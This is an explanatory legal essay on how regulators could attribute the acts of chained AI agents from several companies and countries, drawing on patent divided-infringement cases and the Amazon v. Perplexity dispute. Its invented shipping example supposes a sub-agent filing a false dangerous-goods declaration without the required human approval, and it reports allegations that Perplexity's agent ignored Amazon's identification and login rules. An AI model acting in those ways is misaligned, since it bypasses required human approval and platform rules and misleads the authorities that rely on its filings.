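# Attributing the actions of distributed AI agents to an actor and a place for regulatory enforcement

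## One task, several companies and several countries

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as calling software tools, with limited human direction. Companies have begun to link agents together, so that one agent receives a request and passes parts of the work to others, which may belong to different companies and run in different countries. If such a task breaks a safety rule, a regulator must treat the breach as the act of a particular person or company in a particular place, a step lawyers call attribution. Courts developed tests for attribution before AI agents existed, in disputes over patented processes divided among several companies and in cases about computer crime, data, securities and tax. Whether those tests would work for AI safety rules depends a good deal on how the linked agents are set up.

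### How several companies come to carry out one task

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model inside a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action, such as a search or a form submission, and the result becomes input for the next step. The study, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, counts a system as multi-agent once two or more agents can affect each other's actions or knowledge, even through something as simple as a shared folder.

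Usually one agent, the orchestrator, receives a task, divides it and hands parts to other agents, called sub-agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses the example of a financial analysis. Agent A is the orchestrator and divides the job among three sub-agents. Agent B searches for market news and corporate filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D runs code to find trends in those figures. Agent A then writes the summary. If all four agents run on one company's servers, a regulator's job is fairly ordinary. The job becomes harder when four suppliers are involved. The agents are then part of a multi-party agent system, in which agents, models, tools and servers from different companies together carry out one task.

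Two technical standards make such mixing practical. The Model Context Protocol covers how an agent uses a tool or data source, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers how one agent delegates work to another. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), describes the steps of a delegation. An agent's operator publishes a "card", a small file at a fixed web address that lists the agent's name, provider and skills, where to reach it and how to log in. Other agents use the card to decide whether the agent suits a task, according to the A2A Project's documentation. The orchestrator then sends the task and receives an identification number, status updates such as "submitted", "working", "completed" or "failed", and eventually a result.

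Under the A2A protocol, the agent that delegates a task does not receive the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The protocol's designers left these out on purpose, so that companies can cooperate without opening their systems to one another. For attribution, this means the company handing out the work can have a perfect record of what it asked for and what it got back, but no record of how the answer was produced. More than 150 organisations support the protocol, by Ghumare's count, though that is a weak guide to how much work companies actually pass to one another this way.

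A coordinating agent can also pick specialist agents from other providers while a task is running. In an ordinary supply chain, somebody signs the subcontract. Anita Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog in 2026, points out that in this case no human chose the combination of agents, and the company using the system may not know which ones worked on its behalf. She adds that the exchanges between agents typically go unlogged.

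Agent tasks that cross both company and national borders are not yet common, even though the standards for them already exist. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely design their agents to coordinate. Coding tools start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel, and some customer-service systems pass a query from a routing agent to a specialist one, but the handover is a single step and usually only one agent is active at a time. The researchers had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols.

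They also sort deployments by how much common governance binds the agents, and the sorting is useful here because it tracks how much any one company can see:

| Setting | Who governs the agents | How far one company's control reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | The whole system |
| Federated governance | Several organisations under agreed rules | Its own agents, plus whatever the agreement secures |
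| Open environment | No central authority | Its own agents only |

Most companies rent the model their agents run on from a cloud provider. Cloud providers divide their data centres into regions, and the region that receives a request may not be the one that processes it. On Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, a customer can choose a profile that covers one geography, such as the United States or the European Union, or a global profile, and the service automatically selects the region that will process each request. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* lists three American regions that can process a call from Ohio to one of Anthropic's older models, for example. With a global profile, a request can go to supported commercial regions around the world.

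Customers have a financial reason to accept this. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* puts the saving at roughly 10% compared with a geographic profile, and Amazon bases the price on the region where the customer makes the call, wherever the computation happens. Microsoft may likewise process a request to a "global" deployment in any Azure region where the model is available. Google Cloud warns that it may process requests to its global endpoint (the address to which customers send them) anywhere in the world. An older Google Cloud page told customers that they "can't control or know" which region handles a request.

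All three providers also sell options that keep processing within one geography or one region, so a company that lets its requests be processed more widely has chosen to do so. Even when nobody can predict the location, it may be easy to look up afterwards. Amazon's logs include a field naming the region that processed each request, and they are stored in the region from which the customer called. But an agent may call its model many times during one task, so the model may have run in several places.

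### Who acted, and where

Who acted and where the act took place are separate questions, and a regulator can settle one without making progress on the other. If a single company owns every agent and server in a system spread over five countries, the actor is clear but the place is not. When agents from four companies all run in the same building in Dublin, the place is clear (if the servers' location is what matters), but the regulator still doesn't know which company to pursue. If several companies' agents run on servers in several countries, both questions remain unanswered.

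Once a regulator knows which company acted, it also knows the company's home country. That country has a claim over the company, because a state may generally regulate its own nationals wherever they are. This doesn't establish where the act took place, and other states may have claims of their own.

Technical records give limited help in identifying who acted. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe a "legal attribution gap": they argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and that someone gave it technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the authority behind it was validly granted. They are proposing a legal registry to fill this gap, so they have some stake in its being large. Their narrower point, that the protocols don't establish legal responsibility, holds without the registry. An A2A card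 can name the organisation that provides the agent, which gives an investigator somewhere to start, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for what the agent does on somebody else's task.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists several places to which an AI system's actions could be attributed: the jurisdiction in which the system operates, the location of its servers, the home of its developer or deployer, and the location of the people its actions affect. If a French company runs a French chatbot on French servers for customers in France, all of these are in France, so nobody needs to choose between them. If the same service is spread over several companies and countries, each of these places can be in a different country.

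### Which state may act

"Jurisdiction" covers three different powers, and a state can have one without the others. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* sets them out, following the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, an influential American summary of the subject:

- Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law that applies to particular people, property or conduct.
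- Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to them, generally through courts.
- Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance, generally through the police.

International law allows a state to prescribe rules only for things with which it has a genuine connection. For a task split across countries, the connections that matter most are territory and effects. If a man fires across a border and kills someone on the other side, the first country can claim jurisdiction because the conduct began there (subjective territoriality), and the second because it was completed there (objective territoriality). Effects jurisdiction goes further, covering conduct that takes place wholly abroad but has a substantial effect at home. Competition law is the standard example, since companies that fix prices in one country can push up prices in another without being present there.

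The line between conduct completed in a state and conduct whose effects are felt there is thin, and it may matter a great deal for AI agents. *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), the American Society of International Law's guide for judges, quotes the UN's International Law Commission on the difference. Objective territoriality requires that a constitutive element of the conduct, one of the things that make it an offence, occur in the state's territory, but the effects doctrine does not. If a rule forbids *filing* something, the place of filing supplies an element. If the rule forbids running an unsupervised agent, the place where its output arrives may supply only an effect.

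The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* covers conduct outside the territory that "has or is intended to have" a substantial effect within it. The corresponding section of the Restatement (Fourth), reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, an open casebook page, covers only conduct that has such an effect. Under the newer wording, an attempt that fails to produce a substantial effect would need another basis for jurisdiction.

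States can also base jurisdiction on the nationality of the actor or the victim, or on a threat to their own security. For a few crimes, such as piracy and genocide, they need no connection at all. Several states will therefore often have valid claims to regulate the same conduct, and customary international law does not rank those claims. The Restatement (Third) said that a state must weigh its interests against those of other states before acting. The Restatement (Fourth) dropped this as a requirement of international law because state practice did not support it.

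Most of the practical limits come from domestic law. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. In *Abitron v. Hectronic* (2023), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that without such an indication the relevant conduct must occur in the United States. A safety statute that does not specify its reach could therefore cover much less conduct than international law would permit.

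Enforcement is much more tied to territory than rulemaking is. American courts cannot seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even where the United States had the authority to make the rule, and one state's officers may investigate or make arrests in another only with that state's consent. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1911 that a state may punish someone who acts outside it and causes harm within it as though that person had acted on its soil, but only "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power."

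Unlike a private claimant, who sues over its own loss and asks a court for money or an order, a regulator acts for the public under a statute. It can often demand records or impose a fine before anyone has lost anything, but it usually can't count on a foreign court to collect that fine. This difference matters because many of the best-known tests for split conduct come from private suits, especially over patents. Patent law has the most developed tests because a patent defines a violation as a list of steps (for a method) or parts (for a system) and applies in only one territory, so defendants have had good reason to argue that someone else performed one of the steps or that it happened in another country.

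American courts answered the first argument with the direction-or-control test, which attributes another party's steps to the company that directed or controlled them. *The Federal Circuit’s Divided Path on Divided Infringement* (2024), a post on the patent law blog Patently-O, treats *NTP v. Research in Motion* (2005) as the starting point for the second argument. That ruling led to the control-and-beneficial-use test, which places the use of a system where someone controls it as a whole and benefits from it.

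### The worked example

The facts below are invented, but every part of the machinery resembles something that companies already offer.

Company A, in France, is sending a shipment to Japan. It uses an AI shipping agent that company B, in the United States, sells as a service. A gives the agent the job in one instruction. B's orchestrator, which runs on servers in Ireland, divides the job into parts. It plans by calling a model from company C, and C's cloud provider serves each call from whichever of three regions has capacity.

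Partway through the task, the orchestrator needs customs paperwork. It finds a customs agent through its published card and hands the paperwork to it. Company D, in India, makes the customs agent and hosts it in Singapore. No person at A, B, C or D chose D's agent for this job.

A dangerous-goods declaration is the document in which a shipper identifies hazardous cargo. The customs agent files a false one with the authorities in Japan, and their system accepts it.

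| Company | Home | What it contributes | Where that runs or happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | France | The instruction | France |
| B | United States | The shipping agent and its orchestrator | Ireland |
| C | Not specified | The model behind the orchestrator | Any of three cloud regions |
| D | India | The customs agent | Singapore |

The example also assumes a safety rule that allows an AI agent to file a dangerous-goods declaration only if a human has approved that filing and a log of it exists. The example does not specify which country enacted the rule or which of the four companies it binds. No human approved this declaration, and no log covers the whole task from A's instruction to the filing in Japan.

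## When one company answers for steps another company took

In the shipping example, D's customs agent filed the false declaration. A regulator may prefer to pursue B, which sold the service and whose orchestrator handed over the paperwork, but then it has to show that D's filing counts as B's act. American patent courts have worked on a similar problem for about two decades. A company can try to use a patented process without paying for it by carrying out most of the steps and leaving the rest to somebody else. The patent owner then has to persuade a court to treat the other party's steps as the company's own.

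Nobody infringes a method patent unless every step is performed. Direct infringement, which means carrying out the whole method, does not require bad intent. Under the single-actor rule (patent lawyers usually say "single-entity rule"), one person or company must also have performed all the steps or be legally responsible for all of them. If one company performs three steps of a four-step method and an unconnected company performs the fourth, neither infringes.

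### How the rule took shape

The modern rule comes from *BMC Resources, Inc. v. Paymentech, L.P.* (2007), decided by the Federal Circuit, the American appeals court that hears patent cases. BMC held patents on a way to pay bills by telephone with a debit card and no PIN. Paymentech, a payment processor, offered a similar service. It received card details from a merchant and sent them to a debit network, which forwarded them to the customer's bank. The bank then approved the payment and charged the account. Paymentech could not complete the patented method without the networks and the banks, but BMC argued that the companies' combined action was enough to make Paymentech liable.

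The court held that Paymentech would answer for the other companies' steps only if it had directed or controlled them. Paymentech sent the networks card numbers, names and amounts, but BMC could not show that Paymentech also told them what to do with the data. BMC did not even have evidence of a contract between Paymentech and the banks.

The judges kept the rule narrow to preserve the requirement that someone who merely encourages infringement is liable only if they intended it. If independent companies could infringe directly by happening to complete a process together, patent owners would rarely need to prove intent. The judges also put some of the blame on BMC, which wrote its patent to require four parties when it could have written it around what a single party supplies and receives. They accepted that companies might sometimes use arm's-length agreements to avoid infringing. But a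 company could not avoid liability by contracting out a step, they said, because it would be "unfair indeed for the mastermind" to escape.

A year later, in *Muniauction v. Thomson* (2008, reproduced on the case-law site Hall Approved), the Federal Circuit held that Thomson didn't have enough control over its bidders for their steps to count as its own, even though it controlled access to its auction system and told them how to use it. The system, which ran electronic bond auctions, performed most of the patented steps, but bidders entered their bids on their own computers. The trial judge had told the jury to consider whether Thomson and the bidders knew of each other, whether they interacted, and whether one taught or instructed the other. The Federal Circuit held that none of these questions was relevant.

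### The network that left two steps to its customers

Akamai and Limelight both ran content delivery networks. These keep copies of a website's large files, such as images and videos, on servers in many places, so that visitors can download them from a machine nearby. Akamai had an exclusive licence to a patent owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on one way of doing this. The patent law firm Klarquist quotes one of the patent's claims, the numbered definitions of what it covers, in a digest of rulings. In plain terms, the claim has four steps:

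1. Copy the files onto the network's servers.
2. Tag the files on the web page, which means changing the references to them so that a browser requests them from the network and not from the website's own server.
3. Serve the page itself from the website's own server.
4. Serve at least one of the files from the network.

Limelight copied the files and delivered them. Its customers, the website owners, did the tagging and served their own pages. Tagging is a small job compared with running a worldwide network of servers, but the patent covered only the complete list of steps, so there was no infringement without the customers' two. Both sides agreed at trial that the customers had performed them. The case therefore depended on whether the customers' work counted as Limelight's.

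In 2008 a jury decided that it did and awarded Akamai $45,524,946 plus interest, according to Limelight Networks' announcement of the verdict. The Federal Circuit later broke the sum down into about $40 million for lost profits, $1.4 million as a reasonable royalty and $4 million for price erosion, meaning the lower prices Akamai could charge because of the infringing competition. Then *Muniauction* came out, and the trial judge, who had at first let the verdict stand, overturned it. The dispute took six more years to settle:

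| Date | Who ruled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Jury | Limelight infringed |
| 2009 | Trial judge | No infringement, because of *Muniauction* |
| December 2010 | Federal Circuit, three judges | No infringement |
| August 2012 | Federal Circuit, full court, 6–5 | Limelight could be liable for inducing infringement |
| 2014 | Supreme Court | No inducement unless someone infringed directly |
| May 2015 | Federal Circuit, three judges, 2–1 | No infringement |
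| August 2015 | Federal Circuit, full court, unanimous | Limelight infringed, and the jury's verdict stands |

The 2010 panel recognised only two ways to attribute a customer's step to Limelight, as Finnegan's *Last Month at the Federal Circuit* (2011) reports. Either the customer acted as Limelight's agent, which requires the customer to consent to Limelight's control, or a contract obliged the customer to perform the step. Limelight's contract required customers to tag files if they used the service, but they were free not to use it, so the panel found no such obligation.

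### Inducement when nobody commits the whole violation

Inducement means actively encouraging someone else to infringe. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Federal Circuit Changes Standard for Proving Inducement of Patent Infringement* (2012), the full Federal Circuit ruled that year that a company was liable if it knew of the patent and induced others to perform the steps, and they then performed them, even if no single person had infringed.

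The Supreme Court reversed this in *Limelight v. Akamai* (2014). The Court reasoned that a patent gives its owner a right only to the complete combination of steps. If no single person is responsible for all the steps, nobody has infringed the patent, so there is no infringement to induce. Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the opinion, gave the example of a defendant who pays someone to perform one step of a twelve-step process when nobody performs the others. He argued that without the requirement of direct infringement, a court would have no principled reason not to hold that defendant liable.

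Akamai's side offered two analogies that are also useful for thinking about safety rules. If several factories each release a negligible amount of pollution into a stream and the total does damage, tort law can hold all of them liable. In criminal law, people who divide the elements of a crime between them can all be guilty of it. The Court didn't dispute either point, but held that the analogies don't carry over to patents because of the scope of a patent owner's rights. The polluters had together invaded a legally protected interest, whereas Limelight and its customers, on the Court's assumptions, had not.

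A regulator enforcing a safety rule is trying to prevent a harm, so it is closer to the owner of the polluted stream than to a patent holder protecting property in a list of steps. The limit on inducement is therefore a poor guide to how far a safety rule can reach, unless the legislature writes the rule like a patent claim, as a set of steps that one person must complete.

The Court acknowledged that companies might escape liability by dividing up the steps. It attributed this problem to the *Muniauction* rule, which it had assumed to be correct without deciding, and left the Federal Circuit free to reconsider that rule.

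### The 2015 test

The Federal Circuit reconsidered the case twice. In May 2015 a panel again ruled for Limelight because the case involved "neither agency nor contract nor joint enterprise" (quoted in Freire and Borella, 2015). Judge Kimberly Moore dissented, calling the single-actor rule "a recent judicial creation", and would have treated companies that infringe together like other joint wrongdoers (Ropes & Gray, *Split Federal Circuit Panel Rules That Direct Infringement by Multiple Parties*, 2015).

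Three months later the full court discarded the panel's decision. It kept the single-actor rule, so it did not go as far as Judge Moore had wanted, but it made it much easier to attribute one party's steps to another. The Federal Circuit's *Akamai Technologies, Inc. v. Limelight Networks, Inc.* (2015) gives four routes, of which the first three are forms of direction or control:

- **Agency.** The company acts through an agent, under the ordinary law of agency.
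- **Contract.** The company contracts with someone else to perform one or more of the steps.
- **Condition.** The company "conditions participation in an activity or receipt of a benefit" on the other party's performing a step or steps of the method, and it also "establishes the manner or timing of that performance".
- **Joint enterprise.** Two or more parties act together so closely that each answers for the steps of all the others.

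A company meets the test under the condition route only if it makes a step compulsory and also sets how or when the other party does it. Detailed instructions for a step that people can skip are not enough.

A joint enterprise has four elements, and a claimant has to prove all of them:

1. an agreement among the members, which may be implied;
2. a common purpose for the group to carry out;
3. a shared financial interest in that purpose;
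4. an equal say in how the enterprise is run, which gives each member an equal right of control.

The court also clarified that attribution treats the customers' steps as Limelight's own, which makes Limelight the single actor who performed the whole method. Earlier rulings had used the term "vicarious liability", which ordinarily means that one person is liable for a wrong that another committed. But Limelight's customers had done nothing wrong, since tagging files on one's own website is not infringement.

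Most of the evidence came from Limelight's own documents. The evidence of a condition was its standard contract, which every customer had to sign and which made the customer responsible for identifying the files for delivery by Limelight's current process. Limelight also disclaimed responsibility for failures that arose because a customer hadn't served its content. The evidence on manner and timing included a welcome letter to each new customer, which named an account manager to lead the set-up and supplied an address to build into the customer's web pages. Limelight also gave step-by-step instructions, and the service didn't work for customers who didn't follow them. Its engineers helped with installation, tested the result and remained on call.

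The judges in 2010 had considered the same contract, but they asked whether it obliged customers to tag files, and a customer who didn't use the service had no such duty. The judges in 2015 asked whether tagging was a condition of using the service, and no customer could have files delivered without tagging them.

The 2015 judges held only that a jury could find direction or control on this evidence, because the question is one of fact and an appeals court defers to a reasonable jury. Akamai says it eventually obtained a final judgment of nearly $51 million, which was the 2008 damages plus interest. The two companies then settled. In October 2017 Limelight still owed $40 million in licence payments, according to WilmerHale (2017), one of the firms that represented Akamai.

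### How courts have applied it since

*Eli Lilly v. Teva* (2017) met the test. The patent covered a method of giving a cancer drug, and one step was taking folic acid, which patients did at home. The Federal Circuit attributed that step to the doctor, who carried out the other steps, told patients how much folic acid to take and how often, and would not give the treatment unless they took it. The doctor was therefore a direct infringer. The Supreme Court had required direct infringement before anyone could be liable for inducing it, and with that requirement met, the drug companies were liable for inducement because their proposed labels instructed doctors to do this.

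The patented method in *Medgraph v. Medtronic* (2016) included steps performed by doctors and patients. According to Klarquist's summary of the ruling, they could use Medtronic's system without performing all of those steps. Because Medtronic had not made the steps a condition of using its system, they could not be attributed to it. There was therefore no direct infringer, so the inducement claim failed too.

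*Travel Sentry v. Tropp* (2017) shows that the test can be met without control in the everyday sense. Travel Sentry licenses a logo for luggage locks that American airport screeners can open with a master key. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the government agency that employs the screeners, performed some steps of the patented method when they looked for the logo and opened the lock. The Federal Circuit held that a jury could attribute those steps to Travel Sentry, which had supplied the keys and the training, because the TSA got something of value from the arrangement only by performing them. The benefit could be as intangible as a better public image.

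The test remains good law for method patents, according to IPWatchdog's *Considerations in Divided Infringement Based on Recent Case Law*, but courts use a different test, from *Centillion v. Qwest* (2011), for system patents.

### What the test achieves and where it fails

Limelight's case best illustrates the argument for the 2015 test. Limelight built and ran the network, earned the revenue, and wrote the instructions for the only steps it didn't perform. Under the 2010 rule, it could still avoid liability because its customers were technically free not to use the service. The 2015 test makes a company in Limelight's position liable without extending liability to its customers or to companies that have no dealings with one another.

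One objection is that liability depends a good deal on how a company words its terms. A company that knows the ruling can make the other party's step optional, or not say how and when to do it, and still expect much the same behaviour. A 2015 comment in the National Law Review predicted that future disputes would centre on the meaning of "conditioning" and "manner or timing". Since these are questions of fact, two juries could reach different answers on similar terms, so a company can't be sure in advance whether it will have to answer for a partner's steps.

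I think the more serious problem, for anyone hoping to borrow the test, is cooperation between equals.

In *Golden Hour v. emsCharts* (2010), two companies formed a strategic partnership, made their programs work together and sold them as a unit. The Federal Circuit found no infringement because neither company directed the other. The 2015 judgment overruled that decision to the extent that the two conflict, so the partners might now count as a joint enterprise, but only if they had an equal say in running it. If two companies connect their products through a public standard, without managing anything jointly or setting conditions on each other, neither is responsible for the other's steps under any of the routes. European data law deals with some arrangements like this through a separate category of joint controllers, which has no counterpart in the patent cases.

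### Can B answer for D's filing?

The example's safety rule requires human approval and a log for each filing. If the rule binds whoever files, D has broken it on its own, and the regulator can pursue D without attribution. The regulator needs attribution if it wants to pursue B, or if the rule binds the company that offers the shipping service to the public.

Klarquist notes that the patent rulings leave open who performs a step that a machine carries out when one company wrote the program, another made the processor and a third was using the computer. B runs its own orchestrator as a service, so it is fair to treat the handover as B's act and, by the same reasoning, the filing as D's.

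It seems to matter less than one might expect that no person at B chose D. Under all four routes, courts look at the relationship that existed once D had the job, not at how the parties found each other. Limelight gave every customer the same form contract, and the 2015 ruling would have been the same if customers had signed up through an automated web page.

D is unlikely to be B's agent in the legal sense, even though its product is called an "agent" in software. A legal agent consents to act on another's behalf and under its control. D offers its service to anyone who finds its card, and the A2A protocol gives B no access to D's tools or plan. Joint enterprise doesn't apply either, because B and D share no management and B has no vote in how D runs its business.

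The contract argument is more promising. If D's terms take effect when a customer submits a task, and they oblige D to file the declaration, then B has contracted with another company to perform the step. B would presumably reply that its software accepted those terms without anyone's knowledge. Whether software can bind a company this way is a question of contract law that the patent cases don't settle. If there was no contract, or D promised only to prepare the paperwork, this argument fails.

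For the condition route, suppose B pays D only when the declaration is on file. The payment is a benefit that depends on the step, so the first half of the test is easy to meet. The second half depends on what the orchestrator wrote in its message to D:

- If it sent only the shipment's details, B is in Paymentech's position, having supplied data without instructions on how to use them.
- If it told D to file by six o'clock under a particular cargo category, B has set both the timing and part of the manner, and a court could attribute the filing to B.

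Sending an automated request may not make a company responsible for a step another party performs if no benefit depends on that step. In *IBM v. Booking Holdings* (2019), a ruling that does not bind later courts, Booking's application instructed the user's device to store information, which was a step in IBM's patent. The Federal Circuit held that the user, the device or the browser's manufacturer had done the storing, not Booking. IBM had given up the argument about conditions and benefits, so the case doesn't show whether that argument would have succeeded.

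The roles are also reversed from *Akamai*, where the seller of a service answered for its customers. Here B is D's customer, and sellers usually write the terms. If D will file only for customers who supply cargo data in a set format at a set time, D could have to answer for B's part of the work under the test.

On these facts, B probably does not answer for D's filing, unless there is a contract or detailed instruction that the example doesn't mention. A regulator could still argue for a new basis for attribution. The 2015 judges said that other facts might justify attribution in future, and they cited by comparison a copyright rule under which someone who profits from an infringement answers for it if they had the right and ability to stop it. B earns its fee from A's shipment and could have barred its orchestrator from using unvetted agents.

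Inducement helps only a little. If D broke the rule by itself, there is a complete violation for B to have induced, but under patent law's version B must also have intended it, and nobody at B knew that D existed. If the rule requires B to obtain the approval and D to file, neither has committed the whole violation, so there is none to induce. Even if attribution settled whose act the filing was, a court would still have to decide where it took place, because it treats location as a separate requirement.

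The test also gives B an incentive to be less careful. Suppose B sent customs work only to agents whose operators had a person approve each filing and kept a log in a prescribed form. B would then be making a benefit conditional on the step and setting the manner of its performance, as Limelight did. B would take on less legal risk by giving the job to any available agent and imposing no requirements.

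## When the user, not the provider, is the one who acts

In *Akamai*, the court held a company that ran a network liable for small steps its customers took. With patents on systems, the same court has treated the customer as the infringer, even though the provider owned and ran most of the equipment. The results differ because "use" means something different for each kind of patent. Someone uses a patented method by performing every step of it. A patented system is a combination of parts, such as servers, software and a customer's computer. Someone uses it by putting the whole combination to work and benefiting from the result, which a customer may be able to do with one click.

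If the same reasoning applies to AI agents, a company that requests a task could be the legal actor for everything that follows, including the work of agents it doesn't know about.

### The customer who sets the system going

*Centillion v. Qwest* (2011) concerned a patent on a system that gives people transaction records and summary reports. The system included a back end, which the service provider maintained, and a personal computer, which the end user maintained. Qwest, a telecommunications company, processed data in its back office and supplied software that customers used to manage their billing information. The parties disagreed about whether Qwest or its customers used the system.

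Judge Kara Stoll's opinion in *CloudofChange, LLC v. NCR Corporation* (2024) sets out the Federal Circuit's reasoning, which had two stages:

1. The user is the party that controls the system as a whole and obtains benefit from it. This party doesn't need physical control of each part. It needs to be able to make the parts work for their patented purpose, by putting all of them into service together.
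2. Another party answers for that use only if it directed the user's actions, or if the user acted as its agent.

Qwest's customers were the users. When a customer ran a query, Qwest's back office processed the data in response, and the complete system would never have operated without that request. The same was true of customers who subscribed to monthly billing information, although they didn't have to request each report. At the second stage, Qwest had supplied software and technical help, but customers decided for themselves whether to install and run the software, so Qwest was not responsible for their use.

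The point about subscriptions matters for AI agents because a company might give an agent a standing instruction and then not look at it for months. Under the reasoning in *Centillion*, that instruction would probably make the company the user every time the agent ran.

### Why subscription income was the wrong kind of benefit

The patents in *CloudofChange* covered a web-based system that let shops design the screens on their tills. It consisted of the tills, an internet connection from them to a web server, workstations, and design software on the vendor's server. NCR sold a similar product, NCR Silver, to small businesses. NCR ran the servers, and merchants downloaded an app. Most merchants used their own tablets or computers, and NCR's contract required them to maintain internet access at their own expense.

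CloudofChange dropped every theory of infringement except that NCR itself used the system. CloudofChange's technical expert agreed under cross-examination that the merchants put NCR Silver into service and benefited from it. The jury still found that NCR had infringed wilfully and awarded $13.2 million. The trial judge accepted that the merchants were the users but let the verdict stand because NCR's contract required them to supply the internet connection, one part of the system. He took this requirement to be direction under the *Akamai* test.

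The Federal Circuit reversed that decision in December 2024 and threw out the verdict. CloudofChange had argued that NCR benefited from the whole system through monthly fees, transaction data, and ideas for new products and advertising, among other things. The court held that only the purpose or result described in the patent counts as the benefit, which here was building and editing till screens, and that the merchants received it. If income counted, almost every company that charges for an online service would count as benefiting from its customers' use.

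Merchants had to pay for their own internet access, but this didn't help CloudofChange either, because they were still free never to use the product. In Akamai, Limelight had performed the other steps of Akamai's method itself, so the court only had to examine the steps it left to customers. The court in CloudofChange held that, with a system, the question is whether the provider directed the customer to put the whole system into service. NCR did not make anyone subscribe, download the app or start designing a screen.

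The same contract term can therefore amount to direction if the patent describes a process but not if it describes a system. The wording of a safety rule could matter in a similar way. If the rule forbids submitting a declaration without first obtaining approval, a court might examine who directed each step. If it forbids *using* an agent that has no approval function, the court might examine who put the agent into service, which is probably the customer.

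*CloudofChange* is weaker evidence that providers avoid liability altogether, because the patent owner had given up its claims that NCR induced infringement or made and sold the system, so the court never considered them.

### The shopping assistant

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity put the question to an American court for AI agents. Perplexity, an AI startup, makes a web browser called Comet, which has an optional agent called the Assistant. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how the Assistant works when someone asks it to find a product on Amazon:

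1. The browser, which runs on the user's own computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site, and the Assistant carries them out in the browser.

Perplexity's servers do most of the processing, but they never contact Amazon's servers directly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and four other organisations stressed this point in a brief, and the appeals judges found that it was consistent with both companies' descriptions.

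Amazon requires AI agents to identify themselves and to stay out of the parts of its site that need a login, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleged that the Assistant did neither. After a cease-and-desist letter failed, it sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the 1986 federal hacking statute, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

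On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. The injunction barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect.

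The appeals judges seemed unsure at the hearing in June. Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself, Stockopedia reported. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On August 4 the panel threw out the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls it the first federal appeals ruling on agentic AI and the CFAA. The judges found that the Assistant is a tool, not a person, and that the statute applies to "whoever" gains access. They also found that the user gains access to Amazon, with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity does not. They relied on *Van Buren v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court treated access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. The panel concluded that receiving screenshots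 and returning instructions was not entry.

The second finding mattered most. "Whoever" includes companies, so Perplexity could still have been the one to enter Amazon's computers even if its software could not. Perplexity avoided that conclusion because the requests came from the user's machine. The result therefore depends a good deal on how the agent is engineered. A company that ran the same agent in a browser on its own servers would provide much the same service, but it would have a weaker argument that it never entered anyone else's system.

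McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the judges also worried that ordinary shoppers might be committing a crime if using an unapproved agent counted as unauthorised access. They applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in favour of the accused. Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason as its federal one, even though the state law is broader and can cover a person who *causes* access.

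Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), on which Judge Chesney had relied. Power ran a site that brought a person's social network accounts together. After Facebook told it to stop, Power continued, with its users' consent, to connect to Facebook and have promotional messages sent there, and the Ninth Circuit held it liable. The 2026 panel distinguished that case and another Facebook case, *BrandTotal*, because Perplexity's users reached Amazon through their own computers.

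The judges kept the ruling narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) and, in a footnote, preserved Amazon's power to regulate its users through its terms of service. According to HaystackID, a legal technology company, the judges also accepted that agents with more autonomy might present different facts, and did not rule on a separate fraud provision of the CFAA because Amazon hadn't pursued it on appeal. The ruling addresses only whether Amazon was likely to win, and the case returned to the trial court.

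On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal (Yona, 2026). The Software & Information Industry Association backed the request, arguing that the panel had given too little weight to evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant and had left unclear when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

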